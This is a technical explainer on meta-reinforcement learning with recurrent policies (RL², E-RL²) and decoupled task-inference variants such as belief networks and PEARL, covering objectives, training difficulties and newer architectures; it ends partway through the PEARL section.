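# Meta-reinforcement learning with recurrent policies (RL²) and its decoupled variants: what the agents learn to adapt, and how they are tested

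## Reinforcement learning over many tasks, and what it means to adapt

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In RL², one of the best-known methods, the agent is a neural network with a memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets the network's weights during training, and afterwards the agent adapts to each new task through its memory alone. Duan, Schulman and colleagues in *RL²* (2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) published the idea in parallel. Later researchers built decoupled variants, which give a separate training signal either to the part of the agent that identifies the task or to exploration.

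Researchers turned to meta-reinforcement learning because standard reinforcement learning is slow. Duan and colleagues noted that the best Atari-playing agents of the time needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, close to 40 days of nonstop play, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the gap mainly to the lack of a good prior, since the agent starts every game from scratch. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to learn that prior from other tasks. However, training takes far more data than learning one task would, and the resulting agent may learn quickly only on tasks like those it trained on, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

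### A single task

The standard model of one task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Beck and colleagues write as a tuple $(S, A, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T)$. In a maze with a goal, for example, the states $S$ are the cells where the agent can stand, and the actions $A$ are its moves. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of landing in cell $s'$ after action $a$ in cell $s$, which depends on the walls. $P_0$ is the distribution of starting cells. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step. In the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −0.04 for every time step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the horizon $T$ is the maximum number of steps. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

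One run, from a starting cell to the goal or to the time limit, is an episode. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t .$$

In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces a final reward of 1 to 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and to 0.84 if it takes 17. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

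The goal's position affects only $R$ in this description. Moving the goal leaves the cells and walls unchanged but gives a different MDP, with a different best policy. If the goal never moves, the agent doesn't need memory, because one preferred direction for each cell is enough.

### Many tasks, and the trial

The goal could also move from time to time, without the agent being told where. Each goal position would then define a task, and the task distribution, $p(M)$, would be the rule for drawing positions. Beck and colleagues note that in most studies the tasks share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states. Duan and colleagues varied both the maze layout and the goal.

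The unit of experience is then the trial, a series of one or more episodes in the same task. At the start of a trial, the experimenter draws a goal position, which stays fixed until the trial ends. In each episode, the agent searches from a starting cell until it finds the goal or runs out of time. It keeps its memory from one episode to the next. When the trial ends, the experimenter clears the memory and draws a new goal. The terms vary between papers, which can mislead readers. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for the whole trial and "trial" for a single choice within it, and Beck and colleagues also call the trial a "lifetime".

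During meta-training, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trials. In meta-testing, the agent meets new tasks, usually with its weights fixed. Duan and colleagues, for instance, trained on 1,000 randomly generated small mazes, with two episodes of up to 250 steps in each trial, and tested on 1,000 others. The protocol has changed little since. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), the parameters are again frozen at evaluation, the test tasks are disjoint from the training tasks, and the policy never receives a task identifier or a hidden layout. Withholding this information separates meta-reinforcement learning from multi-task reinforcement learning, where the agent also trains on many tasks but always gets a description of the current one, such as the goal's coordinates, and so doesn't have to discover it.

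Researchers also have to decide which episodes count. In the general objective of Beck and colleagues, with the $H$ episodes of a trial numbered from 0, the weights $\theta$ should maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G_k\right]\right],$$

where $G_k$ is the return of episode $k$ and $K$ is the number of free episodes at the start. With $K=1$ the maze agent may wander through its first episode at no cost, so long as it goes straight to the goal in the second. With $K=0$, the setting of RL², every step of the search counts against it. The two settings reward different behaviour, and a comparison between agents trained for different values of $K$ needs care.

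### Slow weights and fast activations

An agent that must remember where it found the goal needs a network with memory. A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone. A recurrent network also carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, which consists of the current observation, the previous action and the reward that action brought. The weights $\theta$, which are the same at every step, determine how the network combines its previous hidden state with the new input. The hidden state is updated at every step and can in principle hold any summary of what has happened so far. Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), and Wang and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Both designs have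 learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps.

The agent therefore changes at two very different speeds. During meta-training, the weights change a little after each batch of trials and come to encode what the tasks have in common, such as that mazes have walls and that the goal stays in the same place throughout a trial. Within a trial, the activations change at every step and encode what is particular to the current task. Beck and colleagues call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two arms that pay out at unknown rates. Meta-training covered 20,000 machines at 100 pulls each, or two million pulls. The trained agent then had 100 pulls to adapt to a new machine with the learning rate set to zero, so that, as Wang and colleagues put it, "the weights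 are frozen, but the activations are changing".

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trace it to work by Hochreiter and others in 2001 on supervised learning, where a recurrent network received at each step the correct answer to the previous one, and after training kept improving on new problems with its weights fixed. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward. The general phenomenon is now called in-context reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, defines it as improvement through the agent's context, with no gradient updates to its parameters. A recurrent policy meets this definition if it improves through its hidden state.

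How to interpret this is less settled. Wang and colleagues describe the trained network as implementing a second reinforcement learning algorithm, possibly quite unlike the one that trained it. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same idea as a hypothesis about where the adaptation comes from. In a maze, an agent may only need to store one location and go back to it. That is useful but far from a general-purpose learning algorithm, and a rise in return over the trial is not enough to distinguish the two.

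Because the hidden state changes at every step, the agent can adapt before an episode ends. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation experiment that Mirowski and others had run in an I-shaped maze. The goal was in one of four alcoves and moved between trials, but the agent could reach it repeatedly within a trial. A trained recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits, without an episode break or a change of weights. A feedforward network did not improve in this way. It also lacked the reward and action inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, though a network without memory could have made little use of those inputs. Duan and colleagues also report improvement across episodes. In the best of their training runs, successful searches of the small mazes took an average of 52 steps in the first episode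 and 39 in the second.

### The unknown task as a hidden variable

A policy needs memory to adapt, even in a maze with a single junction. Suppose the goal is at the end of the left arm in half of the tasks and at the end of the right arm in the other half. A memoryless policy goes left with some fixed probability $q$, so its chance of choosing correctly is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ in every episode, whatever $q$ is. Even after finding the left arm empty and returning to the junction, it goes left again with probability $q$. A policy with memory can use what it found on its first choice to choose correctly from then on, so it needs to err at most once per trial.

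The junction looks the same in both tasks, so the agent can't tell which task it is in by looking. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations only partly reveal the true state. In Beck and colleagues' formulation, the full state is the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ is the task and $s_t$ is the agent's position in it. The observation consists of $s_t$, the previous action and the previous reward. POMDP observations don't usually include reward, but here it provides evidence about the task. One episode of the POMDP is one whole trial, and the hidden task $M$ stays the same until the trial ends. Duan and colleagues trace this way of treating an unknown process back to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960, in which a controller has to steer a system and estimate it at the same time. In their own mazes, the agent sees only a camera image,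 so it also has to work out its position.

In a POMDP the best action can depend on the whole history of observations. It can also depend on a summary of that history, provided the summary loses nothing relevant, and one such summary is the belief: the probability distribution over tasks given everything the agent has seen so far. Bayes' rule updates it at each step,

$$b_{t+1}(M) \;\propto\; b_t(M)\; p_M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

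so that a task gains probability in so far as it predicted what just happened. Say 20 cells could hold the goal, all equally likely. Each starts with probability 1/20. After the agent has crossed five of them and found nothing, those five drop to zero and the other 15 rise to 1/15 each. An empty cell is evidence, so the belief sharpens well before the first positive reward arrives. When the agent reaches the goal the belief collapses onto one cell, and from then on the maze is an ordinary MDP. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues use a gridworld of this kind in *VariBAD* (2019), one of the decoupled variants. They also stress how special the case is. For most interesting problems the exact update is intractable, and so is planning with the resulting belief, which leaves room for networks that learn to approximate both.

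### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Exploration means acting to gain information about the task, and exploitation means acting on what one already knows to collect reward. The two hardly conflict before the agent has found the goal, since searching for it is the only way to get reward. They conflict once the agent knows a route that works. Suppose it passes an unexplored corridor that has an even chance of being a shortcut. Checking the corridor takes ten extra steps, which lowers reward by 0.4 at 0.04 per step. If the shortcut exists, it saves six steps, or 0.24, in every later episode, so the expected saving is 0.12 per episode. Leaving discounting aside, the detour lowers expected total reward if three episodes remain and raises it if four do. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on the time left, and an agent that removes every uncertainty it can will explore too much.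 The policy that makes this trade-off optimally for a given task distribution is called the Bayes-optimal policy.

Regret measures what ignorance cost the agent. For a bandit, Wang and colleagues define the cumulative regret after $n$ pulls as

$$\text{Regret}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the expected payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm the agent pulled at step $t$. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5, even when it happens to pay out. In the maze the comparison is with an agent that knows the goal from the start. If the shortest route takes 20 steps and a newcomer takes 50 in its first episode and 20 in each one after that, its regret is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 and then stops growing. A regret curve that flattens early is the plainest sign of fast adaptation.

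Duan and colleagues observe that maximising the expected return of a trial is equivalent to minimising its cumulative pseudo-regret, a version of regret stated in expectations. The two are equivalent because the learner's behaviour cannot affect the informed agent's expected return. Even the best possible learner usually cannot achieve zero regret, because a learner that has to search for the goal will sometimes look in the wrong place first.

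### Three families of method

Beck and colleagues sort methods for fast adaptation by how the inner loop works. *Parameterized policy gradient* methods, of which model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) is the best known, adapt by taking gradient steps on data from the new task, typically from a starting point learned in meta-training. *Black-box* methods, including RL², use a general network that maps the whole history of the trial to the next action. *Task-inference* methods train part of the network explicitly to estimate the task, or a belief over tasks, and let the policy act on that estimate.

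Gradient-based methods usually need several complete episodes to get a usable gradient, so most of them cannot adapt step by step as in the I-shaped maze. The other two families, black-box and task-inference methods, are harder to separate because both often use the same kind of recurrent network. Beck and colleagues allow that task inference could count as a subset of the black-box approach. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) divides the landmark algorithms more coarsely, into gradient-based and memory-based learners. The finer division is more useful for RL² and its decoupled variants because it distinguishes methods by their training signal. An RL² network is not explicitly trained to represent the task, so any information its hidden state holds about the goal is there because it helped earn reward.

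## How an RL² agent is trained and how it adapts

RL² gets its name from using one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. Duan and colleagues used a standard algorithm and a recurrent network, both largely unchanged. They changed the network's input, when they cleared its memory, and the span of experience over which the algorithm added up reward.

### The training loop

In the outline below, `θ` stands for the weights, `h` for the hidden state, and `d` for a termination flag that equals 1 when an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.

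```
initialise the weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    for each trial in the batch:
        draw a task M from the task distribution
        h ← initial state;  a, r, d ← placeholders
        for episode = 1 to n:
            s ← a start state of M
            repeat until the episode ends:
                h ← GRU(h, embed(s, a, r, d))
                draw an action a from π(· | h)
                take action a in M; observe s, r, d
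    update θ to raise the return summed over each trial
```

The line that resets `h` is outside the loop over episodes, so the memory lasts for exactly one trial. At the first step there is no previous action, reward or flag, so Duan and colleagues used the code for action 0 and zeros for the reward and flag. The algorithm needs a way to draw tasks from the task distribution, but not a formula for it.

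With no free episodes ($K=0$), the general objective of Beck and colleagues becomes, apart from a difference in discounting,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of episodes in a trial and $T$ the length of each. The step counter $t$ does not restart when a new episode begins, so a reward in the second episode counts for less than the same reward in the first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Duan and colleagues used throughout, a reward 250 steps into the trial has about 8% of the weight of an immediate one. The discount therefore limits how far ahead exploration can pay off.

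### The original network and its updates

At each step, Duan and colleagues' network joins the four inputs into one vector and passes it to a GRU with 256 units. A final layer turns the GRU's output into a probability for each action. In the mazes, two convolutional layers process the camera image first.

The weight updates follow the policy gradient. In its basic form,

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\left(\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'} - b_t\right)\right].$$

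The inner sum is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the trial, and the baseline $b_t$ predicts that sum. An action becomes more likely if the reward that followed it exceeded the prediction. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update. The baseline also needs a memory, because an agent that has already found the target can expect more reward from the same maze cell than one that is still searching. Duan and colleagues used a second GRU network for the baseline, except in the mazes, where the policy and the baseline shared one network and training became more stable.

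Duan and colleagues trained the agent with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. RL² does not require TRPO, but they chose it because it performed well and needed little tuning.

### Why the network needs each input

The current observation shows, fully or partly, where the agent is. The agent can also learn about the task's dynamics from how the observation changes between steps, if it knows which action it took in between.

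The network receives the last action as an input partly because it outputs only probabilities, from which the program draws an action at random. Without that input, a bandit agent could learn that an arm had produced a reward but not which arm it was.

Reward is the main evidence about what the task requires. Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input from their bandit agent. Reward still drove the weight updates, but the agent could not adapt without seeing reward during the trial, and its performance fell to chance even on the easiest machines.

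The termination flag marks the jump back to a start cell. Without it, the agent would have to infer from the view alone that a new episode had begun, and it could wrongly attribute the jump to its last action.

### One trial in a maze

Suppose a corridor runs west from the starting cell to a dead end six steps away, and the target is 14 steps away to the east, around a corner. At the start of the trial, the hidden state contains nothing about this maze, and the weights supply only general search behaviour. The agent goes west to the dead end, returns to the start at step 12 and reaches the target at step 26. The hidden state has to hold a rough estimate of the agent's position and heading, because the camera shows only the view ahead. It also has to record which corridors the agent has tried, or the agent may enter the western one again.

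The next input combines a reward of +1, a termination flag of 1 and the view from the start of the second episode. The agent must now discard its old position estimate, which is wrong, but keep the target's location, or at least the turns that lead to it. Duan and colleagues tried architectures that explicitly reset part of the hidden state at each new episode, but found no improvement over the plain GRU.

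In the second episode, the agent walks the 14 steps directly to the target. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, and ignoring the discount, it earns 1 − 1.04 = −0.04 in the first episode and 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 in the second, a total of 0.40. An agent that forgot the target's location and repeated its first search would total −0.08.

This difference of 0.48 trains the network to remember the target's location. The first episode is over by the time the network receives the reward for reaching the target, so remembering the location cannot raise that episode's return. An algorithm that maximised each episode's return separately would therefore get no signal to reinforce remembering it. A turn into an untried corridor also gets credit for every reward that follows in the trial, including those in later episodes, so training can reinforce exploration even though the objective contains no bonus for it.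 The training signal does not guarantee such behaviour, however, and the trained agents of Duan and colleagues occasionally forgot the target and searched again.

### Origins, and the parallel version

The supervised work of Hochreiter and others in 2001 already had the main elements of this approach. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each new problem used a different function from the same family, and the network needed fewer examples to find the right function as it trained on more problems. Research on learning in networks with fixed weights goes back to Cotter and Conwell in 1990. Schmidhuber and others, who Wang and colleagues believe introduced the term "meta-RL", combined meta-learning with reinforcement learning in 1996, though without a neural network.

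A supervised learner gets the same examples whatever it outputs, but a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect what it sees next. Duan and colleagues point out that their agent must therefore learn to explore as well as to use what it finds.

The two versions of 2016 share the same core but differ in several details:

| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent unit | GRU with 256 units | LSTM with 48 units in small problems; larger, sometimes stacked LSTMs for images |
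| Weight updates | TRPO | Advantage actor-critic |
| Reward prediction | Separate recurrent network, except in mazes | Second output of the policy network |
| Inputs besides the observation | Last action, reward, termination flag | Last action, reward and, in small problems, the time step |
| Typical tasks | Randomly generated, with little shared structure | Tasks with regularities to exploit |

Advantage actor-critic is also a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, but it lacks TRPO's explicit limit on each update. Neither paper tested whether such differences matter, and Wang and colleagues explicitly left architecture comparisons aside. The choice of tasks matters more for what the agents could learn. Duan and colleagues used bandits with independent arms. Wang and colleagues also used two-armed bandits whose payout rates always added up to one, so each pull of one arm gave information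 about the other. An agent trained on these can learn to use that relationship, which a general-purpose bandit algorithm does not.

### E-RL²: exploration episodes that do not count

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed E-RL², a variant of RL² with free episodes at the start of each trial ($K>0$). The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as inputs, but the return that drives the weight update leaves them out:

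$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j r_j\,\chi_E(x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $T$ here is the last step of the trial, and $\chi_E$ is 0 during exploratory episodes and 1 afterwards. Plain RL² already credits an exploratory action with the rewards of later episodes. The change in E-RL² is that immediate reward no longer competes with them.

Stadie and colleagues tested the idea in Krazy World, a gridworld with eight types of tile. Some tiles give reward, some kill the agent, and others block it, teleport it or make it slide. The tile colours and the effects of the controls can change between tasks, so the agent has to find out what each tile and control does. A world can contain several goals, and reaching one does not end the episode. Each test consisted of three exploratory episodes followed by two that counted towards the score. E-RL² had the best final score, while RL²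 scored comparatively poorly and varied widely between runs. Stadie and colleagues inspected the RL² agent's paths and found that it consistently located one goal and then stopped exploring.

The comparison somewhat favours E-RL², because the test scored only the episodes that E-RL² was trained to do well in, while RL² was trained to do well in all of them. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When a world has several goals, even an agent that loses reward while exploring can gain by looking for a second goal early and collecting it again in every later episode. Stopping at the first goal therefore looks like a failure of training as well as a result of the objective.

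The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *The Importance of Sampling in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In the published reviews (2018), one reviewer agreed that the exploratory variants clearly helped but objected that the paper did not define its objective well. The reviewer had deduced from an appendix that three episodes were free and two were scored. Stadie and colleagues call E-RL² less principled than E-MAML, the gradient-based method that inspired it. Beck and colleagues note that free exploration encourages risk-taking, which wastes resources when the risks materialise. E-RL² is therefore better suited to settings where early mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator, than to those where they break equipment.

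### Why training is difficult

The first difficulty is the length of a trial. To learn that storing the target's location was useful, training has to connect an action in the second episode with a change to the hidden state that may have happened hundreds of steps earlier. Backpropagation through time makes this connection by multiplying one matrix of derivatives for each step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_{m}}{\partial h_t} = \prod_{k=t}^{m-1} \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}.$$

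If each factor shrinks the signal by 1%, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps, the maximum length of a trial in the small mazes. If each factor instead enlarges it by 1%, the signal grows about 145-fold over the same 500 steps. Duan and colleagues chose a GRU because of these problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients. A GRU's gates can pass information along almost unchanged, which reduces the problems but does not eliminate them.

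A common remedy is to cut the sequence into pieces and backpropagate only within each piece. In one image-based experiment, Wang and colleagues unrolled the network for only 100 steps at a time, although a trial could last 3,600 steps. The network still carries its hidden state from one piece to the next, so the agent can remember for longer than 100 steps. But because gradients stop at the end of each piece, training gives no direct signal for storing something that becomes useful only in a later piece.

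The recurrent part of an agent may need less training than researchers usually assume. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent unit's weights at their random initial values and trained only the layers around it. On a range of tasks with hidden information, these agents often matched fully trained ones, and some recalled information over hundreds of steps. A random network can retain a trace of its past inputs, which the trained layers learn to use. However, these were single-episode memory and control tasks, not RL² trials. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent units failed at tasks that required counting. This could be a problem in meta-reinforcement learning, since a bandit agent has to keep something like a count of each arm's successes and failures.

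Credit assignment is difficult even when the agent has a perfect memory. The training algorithm has to determine which of several hundred actions made a trial go well, and chance affects the result. The agent may have found the target early because it searched sensibly or because the target happened to be in the first corridor. The baseline removes some of this noise, but averaging out the rest still takes many trials.

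On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues found that RL² fell noticeably short of the Gittins index, a classical method that is close to optimal there. To test whether the network or its training was the limit, they trained the same network by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. This result concerns one architecture on one problem, but it shows that a poor RL² score need not mean that a recurrent policy is incapable of the task.

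Results also depend heavily on the random starting weights. Duan and colleagues found that maze results varied widely between initialisations, and their main maze figures come from the best run. Wang and colleagues trained agents from 100 random seeds on a task where one of two unfamiliar images is rewarding throughout a trial. With two stacked LSTMs, 43% of the seeds reached the maximum score, and with one LSTM, 26% did. For their first bandit experiments, they reported the average of the best five out of 100 randomly chosen settings. Results selected from the best runs are good evidence of what the method can achieve, but they are of little use for predicting how a single training run is likely to perform.

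### How recent implementations differ

Many researchers have replaced TRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler algorithm that also limits the size of each update. Stadie and colleagues used PPO as early as 2018. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues kept the RL² protocol and trained some agents with PPO and others with evolution strategies. An evolution strategy tries random changes to the weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored well. It needs no gradients through time, so RL² agents can be trained without backpropagation.

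TRPO and PPO are on-policy algorithms: they learn from trials produced by the current policy and then discard them. Off-policy algorithms store old trials and reuse them, which saves data when each trial is long. Beck and colleagues consider off-policy algorithms straightforward to use with black-box agents. If the actions are discrete, one option is Q-learning, where the network estimates the return that will follow each action and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. A hidden state saved with an old trial was computed with old weights, so the learner has to run the current network over the stored sequence again to get an up-to-date one. On-policy training is still used in 2026, including in the PPO agents of Li and colleagues.

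The recurrent unit has changed more than the training algorithm. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes that recent meta-reinforcement learning has more often used transformers, which keep the sequence of observations, actions and rewards as their input instead of compressing it into a hidden state. At each step, attention compares the current situation with every stored step and combines them, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A step in the second episode can draw directly on the moment when the agent found the target. During training, the gradient can also pass directly between those two steps.

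Attention takes more computation than recurrence because it compares each step with all the earlier ones, whereas a recurrent unit does a fixed amount of work per step. For a trial of $E$ episodes with $T$ steps each, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation for TrMRL, a transformer agent, is on the order of $E^2T^2$. With ten episodes of 500 steps, that is 25 million units of work, against 5,000 for a method that scales with $ET$, ignoring constant factors. Many agents therefore attend only to a window of recent steps, which brings back the risk of losing early evidence. Beck and colleagues add that transformers can be even harder to train by reinforcement learning than recurrent networks.

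State-space models carry a hidden state of fixed size, as a GRU does, but update it with a largely linear rule, so they train much faster on long sequences. Li and colleagues trained one such model, Mamba, alongside GRUs and simple recurrent networks. *RLBenchNet* (2025) compared architectures for reinforcement learning and found that the original Mamba gave inconsistent results. Its successor, Mamba-2, was competitive with LSTMs and GRUs, trained 5.3 times faster, and used about an eighth of the GPU memory of Transformer-XL, a transformer for long sequences. The comparison covered general control and memory tasks, so it suggests Mamba-2 is a candidate for RL² but doesn't show how well it adapts over several episodes.

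METTA departs further from the original design. Its inputs are the same four as in RL², and Najar and colleagues train it with PPO over full trials, but they split the memory in two. Within an episode, the memory is a small model with parameters $\mathcal{M}$, which takes a gradient step at every time step:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac12 \left\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \right\rVert^2 .$$

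Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned transformations of the current input, and $\eta_t$ is a learned step size. The small model stores the input by learning to predict $v_t$ from $k_t$, and the agent later retrieves it with a query. At the end of each episode, METTA stores a summary vector, and in later episodes it attends to these few summaries instead of to every past step. This reduces the computation to the order of $E^2T$. Duan and colleagues suggested in 2016 that architectures that exploit the division into episodes might do better than a plain recurrent network, and METTA is one such architecture.

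METTA also does not fit neatly the description of RL² as adaptation with fixed weights, because $\mathcal{M}$ continues to take gradient steps during testing. Najar and colleagues resolve this by treating $\mathcal{M}$ as hidden state. $\mathcal{M}$ starts afresh in every episode, while the parameters that determine how it learns change only during meta-training.

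## Designs that separate task inference from control

METTA splits the agent's memory in two, but the return from each trial still trains every part of it. In 2019, three groups of researchers split the training signal instead. Their agents have an inference module, which turns the history of the trial into an estimate of the task, and a policy, which chooses actions from the current state and that estimate:

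$$e_t = g_\phi(\tau_{:t}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\psi(\cdot \mid s_t, e_t).$$

Here $\tau_{:t}$ is the history of states, actions and rewards up to step $t$, and $e_t$ is the estimate. In an RL² agent, the hidden state serves as $e_t$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are trained together to maximize the return. In the decoupled designs, $\phi$ has its own learning signal.

In principle, separating task inference from control loses nothing, because the current state and the belief about the task together summarise everything relevant in the history. But if the agent cannot observe its full state within the task, as in the camera-based mazes of Duan and colleagues, the policy needs its own memory.

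The practical reason for separating task inference from control is that credit assignment is difficult in RL². A prediction target can provide an error signal to the inference module at every step, so the module does not have to learn from a noisy return. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that RL² learned more slowly and less stably than their method in their experiments because its reinforcement learning loss had to be backpropagated through a recurrent network.

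### A belief network trained on privileged information

The simplest target is the task itself. The experimenter designs the task distribution, so the training program has a description of every task it draws. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, use this privileged information to train a recurrent belief network $b_\theta$ by supervised learning. With $y_t$ for the fact to be predicted, the loss is

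$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log b_\theta(y_t \mid \tau_{:t})\right].$$

This loss trains the network to output a belief, meaning a probability for each possible task, although each trial supplies only one correct answer. Suppose four maze cells could still hold the goal, and over many trials with this same history, each cell holds it equally often. A network that gives each cell a probability of 1/4 has an average loss of 1.39. A network that gives one cell 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has an average loss of 1.82, because its loss is high whenever the goal is in one of the other three cells. The true task is effectively a sample from the correct posterior, so the network can learn that posterior without anyone computing it with Bayes' rule.

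Humplik and colleagues tried several kinds of privileged information:

- a description of the task, such as the goal's coordinates or the payout rates of a bandit's arms;
- the action that an expert, trained on that one task, would take next;
- the index number of the training task;
- an embedding of the task, learned in an earlier training phase.

The last three require less of the experimenter, who only has to tell the training tasks apart and return to each one. Humplik and colleagues compared all four kinds of information in an environment called Numpad, where a rolling robot must discover a hidden sequence of tiles on a three-by-three grid. They trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences. All four kinds of information helped, and the task description helped most. Expert actions and pretrained embeddings led to more overfitting to the training tasks. Humplik and colleagues suggest that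 a description is easier to learn from than an index because its structure reflects similarities between tasks. Two sequences that share their first three tiles have similar descriptions but unrelated index numbers.

The policy receives the output of the network's second-to-last layer rather than its final prediction. This layer has more dimensions and contains more information than the final one, which may hold only a distribution over two coordinates, or over the indices of training tasks that will never occur again. Humplik and colleagues also tried giving the policy samples from the learned posterior, but this worked less well.

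The belief network receives no gradient from the actor (the policy) or the critic (the network that predicts returns). It therefore trains only on its prediction task, which removes the need to balance two losses. A comparison agent had the same prediction loss attached to the actor's and critic's own recurrent networks, so the same weights served both prediction and control. The agent with the separate belief network did better, which suggests that the extra information was not the only source of the gain. However, this agent also had an additional network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the gradients.

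The agent needs privileged information during training but not at test time. This information is easy to get in a simulator and harder to get for a physical robot, for example when the friction of the floor is unknown.

### Why old experience remains valid evidence

Separating inference from control also changes which data the learner can use. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task $M$ given a history is proportional to

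$$p(M)\,p_M(s_0)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid \tau_{:i})\; p_M(r_{i+1}, s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The policy never receives $M$ as an input, so its factors $\pi(a_i \mid \tau_{:i})$ are the same for every $M$ and cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. For example, if an agent walked down the west corridor and found it empty, the goal is not there, whatever policy it followed. Humplik and colleagues use this result to train the belief network on trials collected by earlier versions of the policy. The factors would not cancel in recordings of an expert who knew the goal, because the expert's choice of corridor would itself be evidence of the goal's location.

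A network trained on correct targets can still predict inaccurately. Old policies produced different histories from the current one, so a network trained mostly on the old histories may predict worse on the new ones. Humplik and colleagues measured this gap in a task where a point has to find a goal on a semicircle. They used an information bottleneck, which adds noise to a layer and penalises the amount of information that passes through it. Strengthening the bottleneck narrowed the gap and sped up learning.

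### PEARL: acting on one sampled task at a time

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, designed PEARL around reusing old data. Its task embedding $z$ is a short vector, and its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over $z$. The encoder's input, called the context, is a set of $N$ transitions $c_n = (s_n, a_n, r_n, s'_n)$ from the current task. A network turns each transition into a small Gaussian of its own, and PEARL multiplies them:

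$$q_\phi(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\, \mu_\phi(c_n),\, \sigma^2_\phi(c_n)\right).$$

The product is again a Gaussian. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the separate precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average of the separate means. In one dimension, two vague transitions with means 0 and 2 and variance 1 each give a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Adding an informative transition with mean 2 and variance 0.1, perhaps the step on which the agent reached the goal, moves the mean to 1.83 and reduces the variance to 0.08.

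The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. This is justified when the agent observes the full state, because the set of transitions then contains all the evidence about the task. If the agent observes only part of the state, ignoring the order can lose information, since the meaning of one step depends on the steps before it.

At the start of a trial the context is empty, so PEARL draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ uses this sample for a whole episode. PEARL then adds the new transitions to the context, updates the distribution over $z$ and draws another sample. This is a learned form of posterior sampling, in which the agent acts as if a task sampled from the current distribution were the true one.

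The encoder's learning signal comes from the critic, which estimates the return that will follow an action. Leaving out discounting, the critic's loss is

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a,z) - \left(r + \bar V(s', \bar z)\right)\right)^2\right], \qquad z \sim q_\phi(z \mid c).$$

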